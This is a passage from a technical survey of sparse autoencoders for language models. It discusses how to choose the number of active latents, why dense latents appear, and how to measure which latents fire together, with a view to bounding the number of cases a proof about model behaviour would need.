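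The variation in the number of active latents from token to token matters most for the count of possible combinations. Suppose an L0 of 64 comes from half the tokens having 32 active latents and half having 96. At a width of 16,384, there are about $2^{330}$ possible sets of 32 latents and $2^{845}$ of 96, so almost all the possible combinations would have 96 active latents. Except for TopK SAEs, an estimate therefore needs the whole distribution of active latents per token, not only L0.

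### The case for a correct L0

Papers on SAEs usually plot L0 against reconstruction error and treat the choice of L0 as a trade-off, since more active latents give a better reconstruction and fewer give a simpler description. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that there is a correct L0, equal to the number of features active in the model on an average token. If an SAE's L0 is lower than this, it learns the wrong latents rather than just leaving out the weakest features.

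The first tests used artificial data because nobody knows the true features of a language model. In these toy models, each feature is a direction at right angles to all the others, and each activation is the sum of the active features, each multiplied by a random strength. The average number of active features, called the true L0, is therefore known.

The smaller toy model has five features in 20 dimensions. Each is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature tends to fire with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training from this correct solution with L0 set to 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the first. When they made the correlation negative, the latents took on a negative component instead. They suggest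 that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter because the two rarely occur together.

The larger toy model has 50 randomly correlated features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again learned the features exactly. At 18, it mixed some features but still learned many correctly. At 5, none of the latents was correct. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered the SAE's L0 from 20 to 11 during training, it learned the correct features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end.

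### Why training rewards the wrong latents

An SAE allowed too few active latents can learn the wrong ones because training minimises reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE with exactly the right latents for the larger toy model and allowed it only five active latents per input on average. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE that had learned the wrong latents at the same L0. On the usual plot of reconstruction error against L0, the correct SAE would look worse, and researchers would reject it.

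A small example in their proof shows how this happens. Suppose an SAE can activate only one latent at a time. Feature A is active alone on 40% of inputs, A and B are active together on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. Each feature has strength 1 when active. If the latent points exactly along A, the squared error is 0 when A is alone and 1 when both are active, because the latent misses B. The average over all inputs is 0.4. If the latent instead points partly towards B, mixing A and B in the ratio 6 to 4, the error rises to 0.31 when A is alone but falls to 0.08 when both are active, so the average drops to 0.15.

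This is a form of *feature hedging*, a term from earlier work by Chanin and others on SAEs with too few latents. An SAE that can't represent every feature separately reduces its error by putting parts of correlated features into the same latent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, for TopK SAEs without bias terms, the correct latents are not even a local minimum of the expected error if some inputs have more than $k$ active features, so gradient descent will move away from them. The theorem predicts that a latent will take on a positive component of any other feature that the limit of $k$ sometimes cuts off. But in the experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. The trained SAEs have bias terms, which may explain the difference.

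The theorem also raises a problem for TopK SAEs that does not arise in the toy experiments. If the number of active features varies between inputs, some inputs will have more than the average, so setting $k$ to the true average would leave some inputs with too few latents. BatchTopK can give those inputs more latents, so an average that works for BatchTopK may be too low for TopK.

### The search for the correct L0 in real models

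Finding the correct L0 in a real model requires a measure that doesn't depend on knowing the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried two such measures, both based on the decoder directions (the vectors that latents add to the reconstruction).

An earlier version of their work used *decoder projection*. It projects the activations onto all the decoder directions, sorts the results from highest to lowest and takes one from far down the list, typically about halfway. A latent that ranks so low should have nothing to do with the token, so a large projection suggests that other features have got into its direction. The ICML 2026 version replaces this with the average cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, ignoring the sign:

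$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \bigl|\cos(d_i, d_j)\bigr|,$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. If many latents contain a part of the same feature, their directions become more alike and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises. In the larger toy model, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

For language models, SAEs were trained with a range of L0 values to compare decoder projection with sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can detect a property of the text from just a few latents. The probing benchmark has over 100 tasks. In layer 5 of Google's Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the projection fell steeply as L0 rose and levelled off at an L0 of around 200, where sparse probing also worked best. The projection curve had a clear minimum for Llama, but for Gemma it stayed nearly flat beyond 200, with its lowest point somewhere in the flat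 part.

In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, results for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs suggested an L0 of 200 to 250. For JumpReLU, the minimum was clear only when the projection came from about halfway down the list. JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at sparse probing when L0 was high, perhaps because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then looked up the L0 of public SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents. Most were below 100, so they conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. If the right L0 for the models covered by Gemma Scope 2 and *Qwen-Scope* is also around 200, then all the SAEs in those two releases have too low an L0 as well.

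### Doubts about a single true number

The toy experiments show convincingly what happens when activations are sums of separate directions and L0 is too low. The figure of 200 for language models is much less certain, because it comes from a few layers of two small models and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not consider features that are not single directions. Their measures also change little above the supposed optimum, which makes the measures better for ruling out a low L0 than for choosing between 200 and 400. An automatic search for the best L0 during training worked well on toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

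The agreement with sparse probing is useful evidence, but a later audit weakens it somewhat. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin found that a version of sparse probing was the most reliable of the SAE benchmarks tested, but that even this version was poor at distinguishing variants of the same type of SAE. SAEs that differ only in L0 are arguably such variants. Sparse probing may still detect a very poor SAE with an L0 of 10, but the exact position of the peak is doubtful.

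There is also some evidence against the idea that a low L0 damages nearly every latent. McDougall and colleagues scored how interpretable latents are by having a model write an explanation of each latent and then use it to predict which texts activate the latent. A higher L0 improved the reconstruction but hardly changed these scores. If a low L0 did damage nearly every latent, we might expect lower scores there. However, this test might miss the damage, because a latent that contains a small part of another feature could still fire on mostly the right texts. Gemma Scope 2 also stops at an L0 of 150, so its scores can't show whether 200 would be better.

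Even a single SAE may not have one correct L0. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the decoder projections clustered more tightly around zero at an L0 of 750 than at 200, but a separate group had very large values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents were firing too often and others still too rarely.

The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. For the toy model with 50 features, an SAE with only 25 latents had a best L0 of about 7.6 instead of 11. That is the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent. This result supports raising the target L0 with width, as *Resurrecting the Salmon* does, but it doesn't show how steeply to raise it. It also means that we can't carry over an L0 of 200 from an SAE with about 32,000 latents to one with a million.

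Another way to choose L0 is minimum description length, which means choosing the SAE that describes the activations in the fewest bits. The description includes which latents are active, how strong they are and the remaining error. Raising L0 makes the first two parts longer and the error smaller, so the best value depends on how precisely we want to describe the activations. The latents that give the shortest description are not necessarily the features that the model uses.

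Even a correct L0 would not determine which latents are active. Delisle and Tan trained several TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting point. Of the 50 latents that mattered most for the model's predictions, only about 6% on average had a close match in another run. Adding a small penalty on the strengths of the latents raised this to 95%, while L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5. Two SAEs with the same L0 can therefore group the same tokens differently.

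### How the choice of L0 affects the count

The number of patterns depends on the SAE as well as the model. Google trained SAEs with targets of 10, 50 and 150 active latents per token on the same layers of the same models. At a width of 16,384, raising the target from 10 to 150 increases the maximum number of patterns from $2^{118}$ to $2^{1226}$ for the same model and text. The number of patterns that actually occur is likely to rise too.

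A lower L0 would give a proof fewer cases, but each case would probably be less uniform, because two tokens with the same pattern of active latents can differ in anything the SAE leaves out. Delisle and Tan measured how much variance two SAEs with about 16,000 latents left unexplained in layer 13 of Gemma 3 1B, excluding the single direction in which the activations vary most. The SAE with an L0 of 21.5 left 36% unexplained, and the one with an L0 of 61 left 27%. Feature hedging makes the cases even less uniform, because a latent that contains parts of several features can fire for different reasons on different tokens.

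A proof can work even if the SAE hasn't found the true features, as long as there are few enough cases and each allows a useful bound. So the best L0 for a proof could be well below 200, even if Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right. But estimating how many feature combinations occur in the model itself requires an SAE whose L0 matches the number of features that are really active. Most available SAEs would probably give too low an estimate.

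## Latents that fire very often

L0 is the sum of the latents' densities, so two SAEs with the same L0 can spread their activity in very different ways. At a width of 16,384 and an L0 of 64, the same 64 latents could fire on every token while the rest never fired, and there would be only one pattern. Or each latent could fire on one token in 256, and nearly every token might have its own pattern. Real SAEs lie between these extremes, with most latents firing rarely and a small group firing on a large share of tokens. Whether a proof includes these dense latents in its cases affects both the number of cases and how much the proof can guarantee.

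### How common dense latents are

Sun and colleagues counted a latent as dense if it fired on more than 10% of tokens, and examined Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 latents at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. The share of dense latents hardly changes between layers 5 and 23. It jumps occasionally in the first five layers, mostly because of latents just above the threshold, and rises in the last two. In layer 25, the last, one group of 21 latents makes up 20% of the dense ones, which implies about 105 in total, or 0.6% of the SAE. Since each fires on more than 10% of tokens, together they add more than 10 to the SAE's L0.

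Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, used a much higher threshold and counted latents that fire on more than 90% of inputs. Across more than 600 SAEs, the median share of such latents was 0.02% to 0.04%, which would be three to seven latents in an SAE of width 16,384. The highest share was 10.18%.

The density of an SAE's most frequent latent also varies with the type of SAE. Zhang and Wang found a median density of 0.60 for TopK SAEs and 0.75 for BatchTopK SAEs. The median was at least 0.99 for JumpReLU, plain ReLU and Gated SAEs (which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly).

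### Whether training creates them

The usual ways of making an SAE sparse do nothing to prevent dense latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025), part of a longer post on their SAE work. An L0 penalty depends only on the average density, so one latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. If the dense latent reduces the reconstruction error more, training will favour it. Much the same is true of TopK, which fixes the number of active latents but not how often each one fires.

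When L0 is very high, many of an SAE's active latents can be dense. An SAE with $k$ active latents could learn the $k$ directions in which the activations vary most, as principal component analysis does, and use them for every token. Gao and colleagues suspected that this solution would become competitive as $k$ approached the number of dimensions. They tested this by measuring the average density of the 768 densest latents in SAEs for GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Dense solutions began to appear at around $k$ = 256 and were clear at $k$ = 512, where making the SAE wider no longer improved reconstruction much and the latents were noticeably harder to interpret.

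An L0 of 256 is a third of the number of dimensions in GPT-2 small. The same proportion in Gemma 2 2B would be an L0 of 768, close to the 750 at which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspected that some latents were firing too often. The binomial coefficient's upper bound on the number of combinations is especially misleading in this range because it keeps rising with $k$.

Smith and colleagues tried to remove dense latents with a different penalty. If $p_i$ is the density of latent $i$, estimated on each training batch, the penalty has the form

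$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i\left(1+\frac{p_i}{p_0}\right).$$

The first term is the ordinary L0 penalty. The second grows with the square of the density and exceeds the first when $p_i$ is above the chosen scale $p_0$. With $p_0$ = 0.1, the total penalty is six times the L0 penalty alone for a latent at density 0.5, but only 1% larger for a latent at density 0.001.

The SAEs had 131,072 latents and were trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated dense latents and had little effect on how often other latents fired. Reconstruction at the same L0 was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU penalty, but compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

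Smith and colleagues measured interpretability with much the same explanation-based scores as McDougall and colleagues. The scores showed no clear pattern when every latent counted equally, but the new penalty tended to beat the ordinary one when they weighted latents by density, so that the average reflected the latents a reader would meet on a typical token. With both penalties, denser latents tended to have lower scores at every level of L0, although the SAEs trained with the new penalty still had some latents that were both frequent and interpretable. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between density and interpretability, so the tendency for denser latents to score lower may not hold everywhere.

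Smith and colleagues weren't sure that removing dense latents was an improvement, because the penalty might just split each one into several rarer latents that are equally hard to interpret. A reader commented on the post that if the dense latents represent a part of the activation that is always in use, splitting them moves the SAE away from the model's features. One of the researchers replied that this was quite plausible. Google nevertheless used a frequency penalty in Gemma Scope 2, so those SAEs have few dense latents, if any.

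The best evidence that dense latents reflect something in the model comes from a retraining experiment. Sun and colleagues took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, set the activations to zero in the subspace spanned by its dense latents, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents, dense latents formed again. The results were the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. If dense latents were only a by-product of training, the new SAE should have formed them from whatever activations remained.

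This shows that dense latents come from a particular part of the activation, but not that each one is a feature. Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Dense latents may also span the right subspace but point in the wrong directions, because when latents often fire together, many different sets of directions can reconstruct the subspace equally well. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the workshop version of the study, reports that SAEs with different random starting points find the same dense subspace but different latents within it. The retraining experiment also covers only the final layer, which has more dense latents than the middle layers, and different kinds.

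### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six types with automatic tests.

| Type | What it tracks | Test | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4, positive or negative | Sentence and paragraph types mainly before layer 10, text position throughout |
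| Context-binding | A topic that differs from text to text | Steering changes the topic as expected in over 75% of flips | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 0.2 of the encoder vector lies in the ten directions that the output matrix uses least | Last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character | Last layer |
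| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Word class predicts firing with a score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance | Early layers |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | Most layers |

These six types cover fewer than half of the dense latents. The cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, and a few latents passed two tests. But results from GPT-2 small support the position type. Gao and colleagues found that the two densest latents in that model were always the same, however they trained the SAE. One is active on about 40% of tokens and fires more strongly towards the end of the passage. The other is active on about 35% and fires more strongly towards the beginning.

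It makes sense for a model to track position at every token. But the information in a position latent is mostly in how strongly it fires. This matters for a proof because knowing that the latent is on narrows down the position only roughly.

Context-binding latents are a bigger problem, because the same latent seems to stand for different things in different texts. Sun and colleagues tested this with pairs of latents that point in opposite directions. They pushed Gemma's activations towards one latent or the other while it continued a text. A second language model judged which latent's earlier passages the continuation resembled. For the pairs that worked best, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that these latents have a fixed but very abstract meaning.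 If the meaning isn't fixed, the inputs that activate such a latent have little in common that a proof could use.

### Opposite pairs

A latent can't have a negative strength, so one latent can cover only one side of a direction. If the model uses both sides, the SAE needs a second latent that points the other way. Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score,

$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\;\cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

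where $w_i$ and $d_i$ are the encoder and decoder directions of latent $i$. The score is close to 1 if some other latent is nearly opposite in both. (Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found none.) Most dense latents scored high, and above a density of 0.3 the majority scored over 0.9. The pattern held for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs and for both Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2.

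Two separate latents have four joint states: both off, both on, or either one on alone. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, most dense latents never fire together with their opposite, which leaves three states. Gao and colleagues had noticed opposite pairs earlier. They guessed instead that training had partly failed and that the rarer latent cancels out unwanted firing of the other, which would require both to fire at once.

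With fixed thresholds, the count depends little on which explanation is right. If two latents have exactly opposite encoder directions, whether each one fires depends only on the activation's position along a single line. Their two thresholds divide that line into three pieces, so the pair has only three states. A different latent fires alone in each outer piece, and in the middle piece either both fire or neither does. Real pairs are only nearly opposite, so a fourth state may occur occasionally.

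If each of 50 such pairs has three possible states instead of four, the maximum number of combinations falls from $4^{50}$ (100 bits) to $3^{50}$ (79 bits), which is still far too many to help with a proof.

### What density does to the count

A latent that is always on does not increase the number of distinct patterns. Any other latent can at most double it, because each pattern of the remaining latents may occur both with and without that latent. But if the latent is rare, most of the patterns it adds will be rare too. The effective number of patterns, which is two to the power of their entropy in bits, accounts for this. The table shows the most that a single latent can add.

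| Density | Bits added, at most | Effective number of patterns multiplied by, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

A latent reaches these limits only if it fires independently of all the others. A hundred independent latents at density 0.1 would add 46.9 bits. Numbering every token in a corpus of two trillion takes only 41 bits, so these latents alone could give nearly every token its own pattern. If they instead formed 50 pairs whose two members never fire together, the total would fall only to 46.1 bits, because two independent latents at density 0.1 rarely coincide anyway. The reduction is larger when each latent has density 0.4, from 1.94 bits per pair to 1.52.

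The SAE for layer 25 has about a hundred dense latents, so this example is close to a real one. Those latents are not independent, so the true figure must be lower, but the densities alone don't determine how much lower. The few latents that fire on over 90% of tokens matter much less, since seven of them add at most about 3 bits.

Dense latents still add less to the count than sparse latents that take up the same share of L0. A latent at density 0.5 adds at most 1 bit, whereas 500 latents at density 0.001 can add 5.7 bits. A frequency penalty that holds L0 fixed therefore tends to raise the number of possible combinations. If it splits a latent at density 0.5 into five latents at density 0.1 that never fire together, the number of states rises from two to six and the entropy from 1 bit to 2.16 bits, although the new latents may represent the same property of the text.

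### Keeping them in the pattern or leaving them out

Keeping dense latents in the pattern gives a proof more cases, with less variation to allow for within each. The gain may be small, because the pattern records only one thing about a dense latent, which is roughly which side of a direction the activation is on. The boundaries between cases would also depend on the SAE's random initialization, because the individual dense latents do.

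The alternative is to define the pattern by the sparse latents only and treat the dense part as a continuous background. Delisle and Tan did this for a single direction, though not as part of a proof. They removed the direction in which activations vary most and trained the SAE on the rest, so it no longer had to use latents to rebuild that direction. They then added the removed part back exactly, as one number per token. With 64 active latents in both versions, the error in reconstructing everything outside that direction fell by between 0.8% and 33.9%, depending on the model. Sun and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests that this could work for the whole dense subspace, since the SAE trained without that subspace had hardly any dense latents.

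An SAE can add the background back for each token, whereas a proof has to hold for every background value in the range it allows, because each case contains many tokens with different backgrounds. Suppose that the correct next token leads its closest rival by 2 points, and that each of 50 background directions can change this lead by up to 0.1 in either direction. If they vary independently, their combined effect will usually be below 1, and the model will nearly always be right. But the proof must also allow for all 50 lowering the lead by 0.1 at once, a total of 5, so it fails for the entire case. The small leftover terms in max-of-k caused the same difficulty. Splitting each range in half would tighten the bound, but it would produce $2^{50}$ combinations, about as many cases as keeping the dense latents would have.

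The background of frequent latents is also sizeable. Zhang and Wang found that the ten most frequent latents account for a median of 7.8% of the total activation strength on an input, and for over 30% in some SAEs. Existing tools for bounding a network's behaviour over a continuous range lose precision. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computed guaranteed bounds on the mismatch between Gemma Scope SAEs and the models they describe. These bounds held at every layer, but they grew with depth and were looser than those for a comparable tool without JumpReLU. The study attributes this to the jump in JumpReLU, where a latent goes straight from zero to its threshold but the method has to allow for all the values in between. A proof could avoid this particular problem by treating the background as a position along each direction instead of as latents that switch on and off.

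In some models, a few unusual tokens account for most of the range. Delisle and Tan found that one direction holds 97% of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 3% if they exclude the first position in each text. A proof could treat the first position as a separate case and probably allow a much narrower range for all other tokens. This wouldn't be enough for Qwen 2.5 7B, where one direction still holds 99.7% of the variance after this exclusion.

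In a proof, the choice could also differ by type of latent. In the last layer, nullspace latents are good candidates for the background. Sun and colleagues found one pair that affects the model's confidence, mainly through the final normalisation step, which divides the activation by its size. Dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change which token scores highest, so a proof about accuracy could allow this pair a wide range with little loss. By the earlier estimate, nullspace latents make up 40% of the dense latents in that layer, though some of them may affect accuracy more than this pair does.

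Alphabet latents, by contrast, raise or lower the scores of all tokens that start with a given letter. Without knowing their strengths, we might not be able to prove whether the model prefers "Rome" or "Paris". The broad ones that Sun and colleagues list have densities between 0.11 and 0.16. If all 21 dense alphabet latents are in that range, keeping them adds at most about 13 bits, which multiplies the effective number of cases by up to about 10,000.

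## Which latents fire together

The number of combinations reaches the limits set by the latents' densities only if latents fire independently, which they don't. A latent for "Monday" will rarely fire without a more general latent for time words, and we wouldn't expect it to fire on the same token as a latent for "Tuesday". Each such dependence makes some combinations rarer or impossible. To find out how much this lowers the count, we need to measure how far pairs of latents depart from independence.

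### Measuring a pair

Suppose in a sample of a million tokens, a latent for time words fires on 10,000 tokens and a latent for "Monday" fires on 1,000. They fire together on 800 tokens, which is their joint count. If they were independent, their expected joint count would be the number of tokens times both densities, or 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10. The pair therefore co-occurs 80 times as often as it would by chance.

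Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both latents fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. Here it is 800/(10,000 + 1,000 − 800), or 0.078. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two on-off records:

$$\varphi_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}},$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the densities and $p_{ij}$ is the share of tokens on which both latents fire. For this pair, phi is 0.25. The table compares it with three other made-up pairs.

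| Pair | Densities | Joint count | Expected count | Jaccard | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time words and "Monday" | 0.01, 0.001 | 800 | 10 | 0.078 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated dense latents | 0.3, 0.3 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Sparse latents that never meet | 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 100 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Dense latents that never meet | 0.4, 0.4 | 0 | 160,000 | 0 | −0.67 |

The joint count and Jaccard similarity are both higher for the unrelated dense latents than for the "Monday" pair, because dense latents overlap a lot by chance. Dividing the joint count by the count expected by chance corrects for this but is unreliable for rare latents. If two latents fire on 100 tokens each, a single token on which both fire makes the joint count 100 times the expected count.

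Phi also corrects for density, but its range depends on the densities. Two latents that never fire together can have a phi of −0.67 or −0.01, depending on how dense they are, so a value near zero doesn't show that sparse latents are independent. Phi and Jaccard similarity also understate implication. If the time latent fired on every "Monday" token, phi would still be only 0.31 and Jaccard similarity 0.1, because most time words aren't "Monday". To detect implication, we can divide the joint count by the count of the rarer latent, which gives 0.8 for these two latents and would give 1 for a perfect implication. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) calls this the overlap coefficient.

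### Co-occurrence in GPT-2 and Gemma

In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom compared observed co-occurrence with the expected rate $p_i \times p_j$ in seven SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 49,152 latents. They sampled about two million tokens and counted a latent as active only if its strength was above 1.5, to reduce noise. They also studied Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

In both models, co-occurrence rates varied much more from pair to pair than independence would predict. Many pairs fired together far less often than chance, and some far more often. Pairs above chance became less common as the SAEs got wider. In GPT-2, the average number of active latents rose with width and levelled off at about 30 per token. This count leaves out latents with an activation strength of 1.5 or less, so the full number of active latents must be higher.

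Some of these results follow partly from arithmetic. In a TopK SAE with 64 active latents, every token has exactly 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 active pairs. Independent latents with the same densities would average between 2,016 and 2,048 pairs per token. Because the two totals are so close, if some pairs co-occur far more often than chance, others must co-occur less often. The GPT-2 SAEs use ReLU, so their totals can vary more.

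Width has a similar effect. A token with 30 active latents has 435 active pairs, however wide the SAE is. The narrowest GPT-2 SAE has about 295,000 possible pairs and the widest has 1.2 billion, so the average co-occurrence rate per pair has to fall as width grows. In the widest SAE, two latents of average density would fire together by chance less than once in two million tokens. If they never fire together in the sample, that is almost no evidence about whether they exclude each other.

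Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, used a larger sample of 35 million tokens and an SAE trained on GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64. The absolute value of phi averaged 0.0023 over about 209 million pairs. The latents are clearly dependent, because sampling noise alone would give an average of only about 0.0001 (treating the tokens as separate draws). Phi can be this small even for strongly dependent latents, because the average density is only 0.003, and two latents of that density that never fire together have a phi of −0.003. The average doesn't show whether the dependence comes from a few strong links or a great many weak ones, but Levinson argues that weak ones dominate.

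### From pairs to clusters

Clarke and colleagues also looked for larger groups. They drew a graph with a point for each latent and a line between any two that co-occurred, weighted by Jaccard similarity. At first, weak lines connected a large number of latents. They removed every line below a cutoff, which they set so that the largest connected group had at most 200 latents. Most latents then had no lines, and a small fraction formed clusters. Clusters were smaller in wider SAEs and, for Gemma, in SAEs with a lower L0.

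The method can't establish Clarke and colleagues' conclusion that most latents are independent. A latent with no links may still have many dependences below the cutoff, and the cutoff differs between SAEs. In Gemma, the cutoff was very high until they excluded special tokens, because so many latents fired together on the marker that starts each text. Using Jaccard similarity also removes many links between general and specific latents, such as the link between a latent for time words and one for "Monday". The activation threshold hides any co-occurrence in which either latent fires weakly.

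Latents in the same cluster don't necessarily fire together. One cluster in layer 0 of GPT-2 has a latent for each day of the week and an eighth latent connected to them. The eighth fires alongside a day's latent when the token has no leading space, so it distinguishes "Monday" from " Monday". Eight latents have 256 possible on-off combinations, but only 16 can occur if at most one day's latent is active at a time.

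Treating each cluster as a single unit would hardly shorten the patterns. In Gemma, the number of active clusters per token (counting isolated latents as clusters of one) was close to the number of active latents. Most latents active on the same token therefore belong to different clusters.

Li and colleagues grouped latents at a much coarser scale. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. When they used phi to divide about 16,000 latents from layer 12 into two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three groups, the English latents split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. Latents in the same group also tended to have similar decoder directions, and phi matched these directions better than the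 other measures did.

These groups show that the topic narrows down which latents are likely to fire, but not which latents fire together on a single token. Latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday", for example, can easily fire in the same block without ever firing on the same token. Even if the topic restricted every token to half of the SAE's latents, that would remove only about one bit per active latent, or 64 of the 600 bits in the worked example.

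Latents in different layers also fire together. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) connected latents in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B if their strengths correlated above 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt. After they removed latents with a density above 0.01, the remaining groups included one for China and others for relations such as "capital city". The main China group was the same whether the prompt asked about China's capital or its currency.

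The prompts were short, so any two latents that fire only on "China" will correlate almost perfectly, whatever their roles. Deng and colleagues got stronger evidence by switching off the group of latents for one country and amplifying the group for another. The model then gave the second country's capital, currency or language 96% of the time. A similar test with verbs worked only 48% of the time. These links suggest that the pattern in one layer often repeats information from the layer below, so a token's patterns across $L$ layers vary much less than $L$ independent patterns would.

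### Why latents depend on each other

Some latents fire together because a specific feature implies a general one. Every "Monday" is a time word, so a latent for "Monday" should fire only when a latent for time words does. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) test this with activation coverage, the share of the specific latent's tokens on which the general latent also fires. They warn that high coverage doesn't guarantee related meanings. In one of their SAEs, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" also fired weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired.

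Such false implications seem to be common. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* looked in 36 Gemma 2 2B SAEs for latents where a broader latent also fired on at least 70% of their tokens. For 87% of them, the broader latent fired on more than a tenth of all tokens. In a sample of these pairs, the specific latent was a subtype of the broader one in only 3% of cases. When the broader latent fired on less than 1% of tokens, this rose to 70%, with examples such as Reuters and CNN under news media. A false implication still reduces the number of patterns if it holds reliably, since "Republican" would then never fire without the time latent. But there is no obvious reason for the two to fire together that a proof could use.

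Cao and colleagues also build implication between latents into their Tree SAE. A latent with a parent can fire only if the parent does, so the two have three possible joint states instead of four.

Latents are often mutually exclusive because a token is normally only one word with one meaning. Levinson found that an ordinary SAE had a single latent for "too" in both "too hot" and "me too". Adding a penalty that discourages latents from sharing directions produced a separate latent for each sense. Most uses of "too" have only one of these senses, so the new latents should rarely fire together.

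A shared topic has the opposite effect. "December" and "Christmas" mean different things, but they often appear in the same passage. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia text, and trained small autoencoders to compress these records. The autoencoders stored correlated words in similar directions when they had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights, so "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". If language models do the same, an activation for "Christmas" will contain part of the "December" direction, and both latents may fire when only one of the words is present.

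A model also gathers information from earlier tokens to predict the next one. In an example from *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025), the model has to combine "muddy footprint" and "broken window" in one activation to predict "burglary". Two features with different meanings then occur on the same token because the prediction depends on both.

Latents that would otherwise exclude each other can fire together when the text is ambiguous. Clarke and colleagues found one GPT-2 latent for "how" in questions ("How did you guys meet?") and another for "how" as a matter of degree ("how difficult this issue is"). In clear cases, one of them dominated. In "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement, the activation was split between them. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this reflects uncertainty in the model, but they relied on inspecting examples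 and didn't test the idea by changing the activations.

Other combinations seem to have a meaning of their own. In Gemma, the latents for "some of" and "all of" fire together on "most of". Their relative strengths vary gradually from "many of" to "almost all of", so phrases with different meanings can have the same active pattern. But latents that often fire together don't always have a recognisable joint meaning. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* examined 120 pairs that fired together at least five times as often as expected by chance. A simple rule described the shared tokens well for 31% of the pairs, but one pair whose shared tokens had no describable pattern fired together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

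Because of feature hedging, a latent can also contain parts of other features that correlate with its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found more of this mixing in a toy model when the correlation was stronger. The measured dependence between latents can therefore differ from the dependence between the model's features.

### Feature absorption

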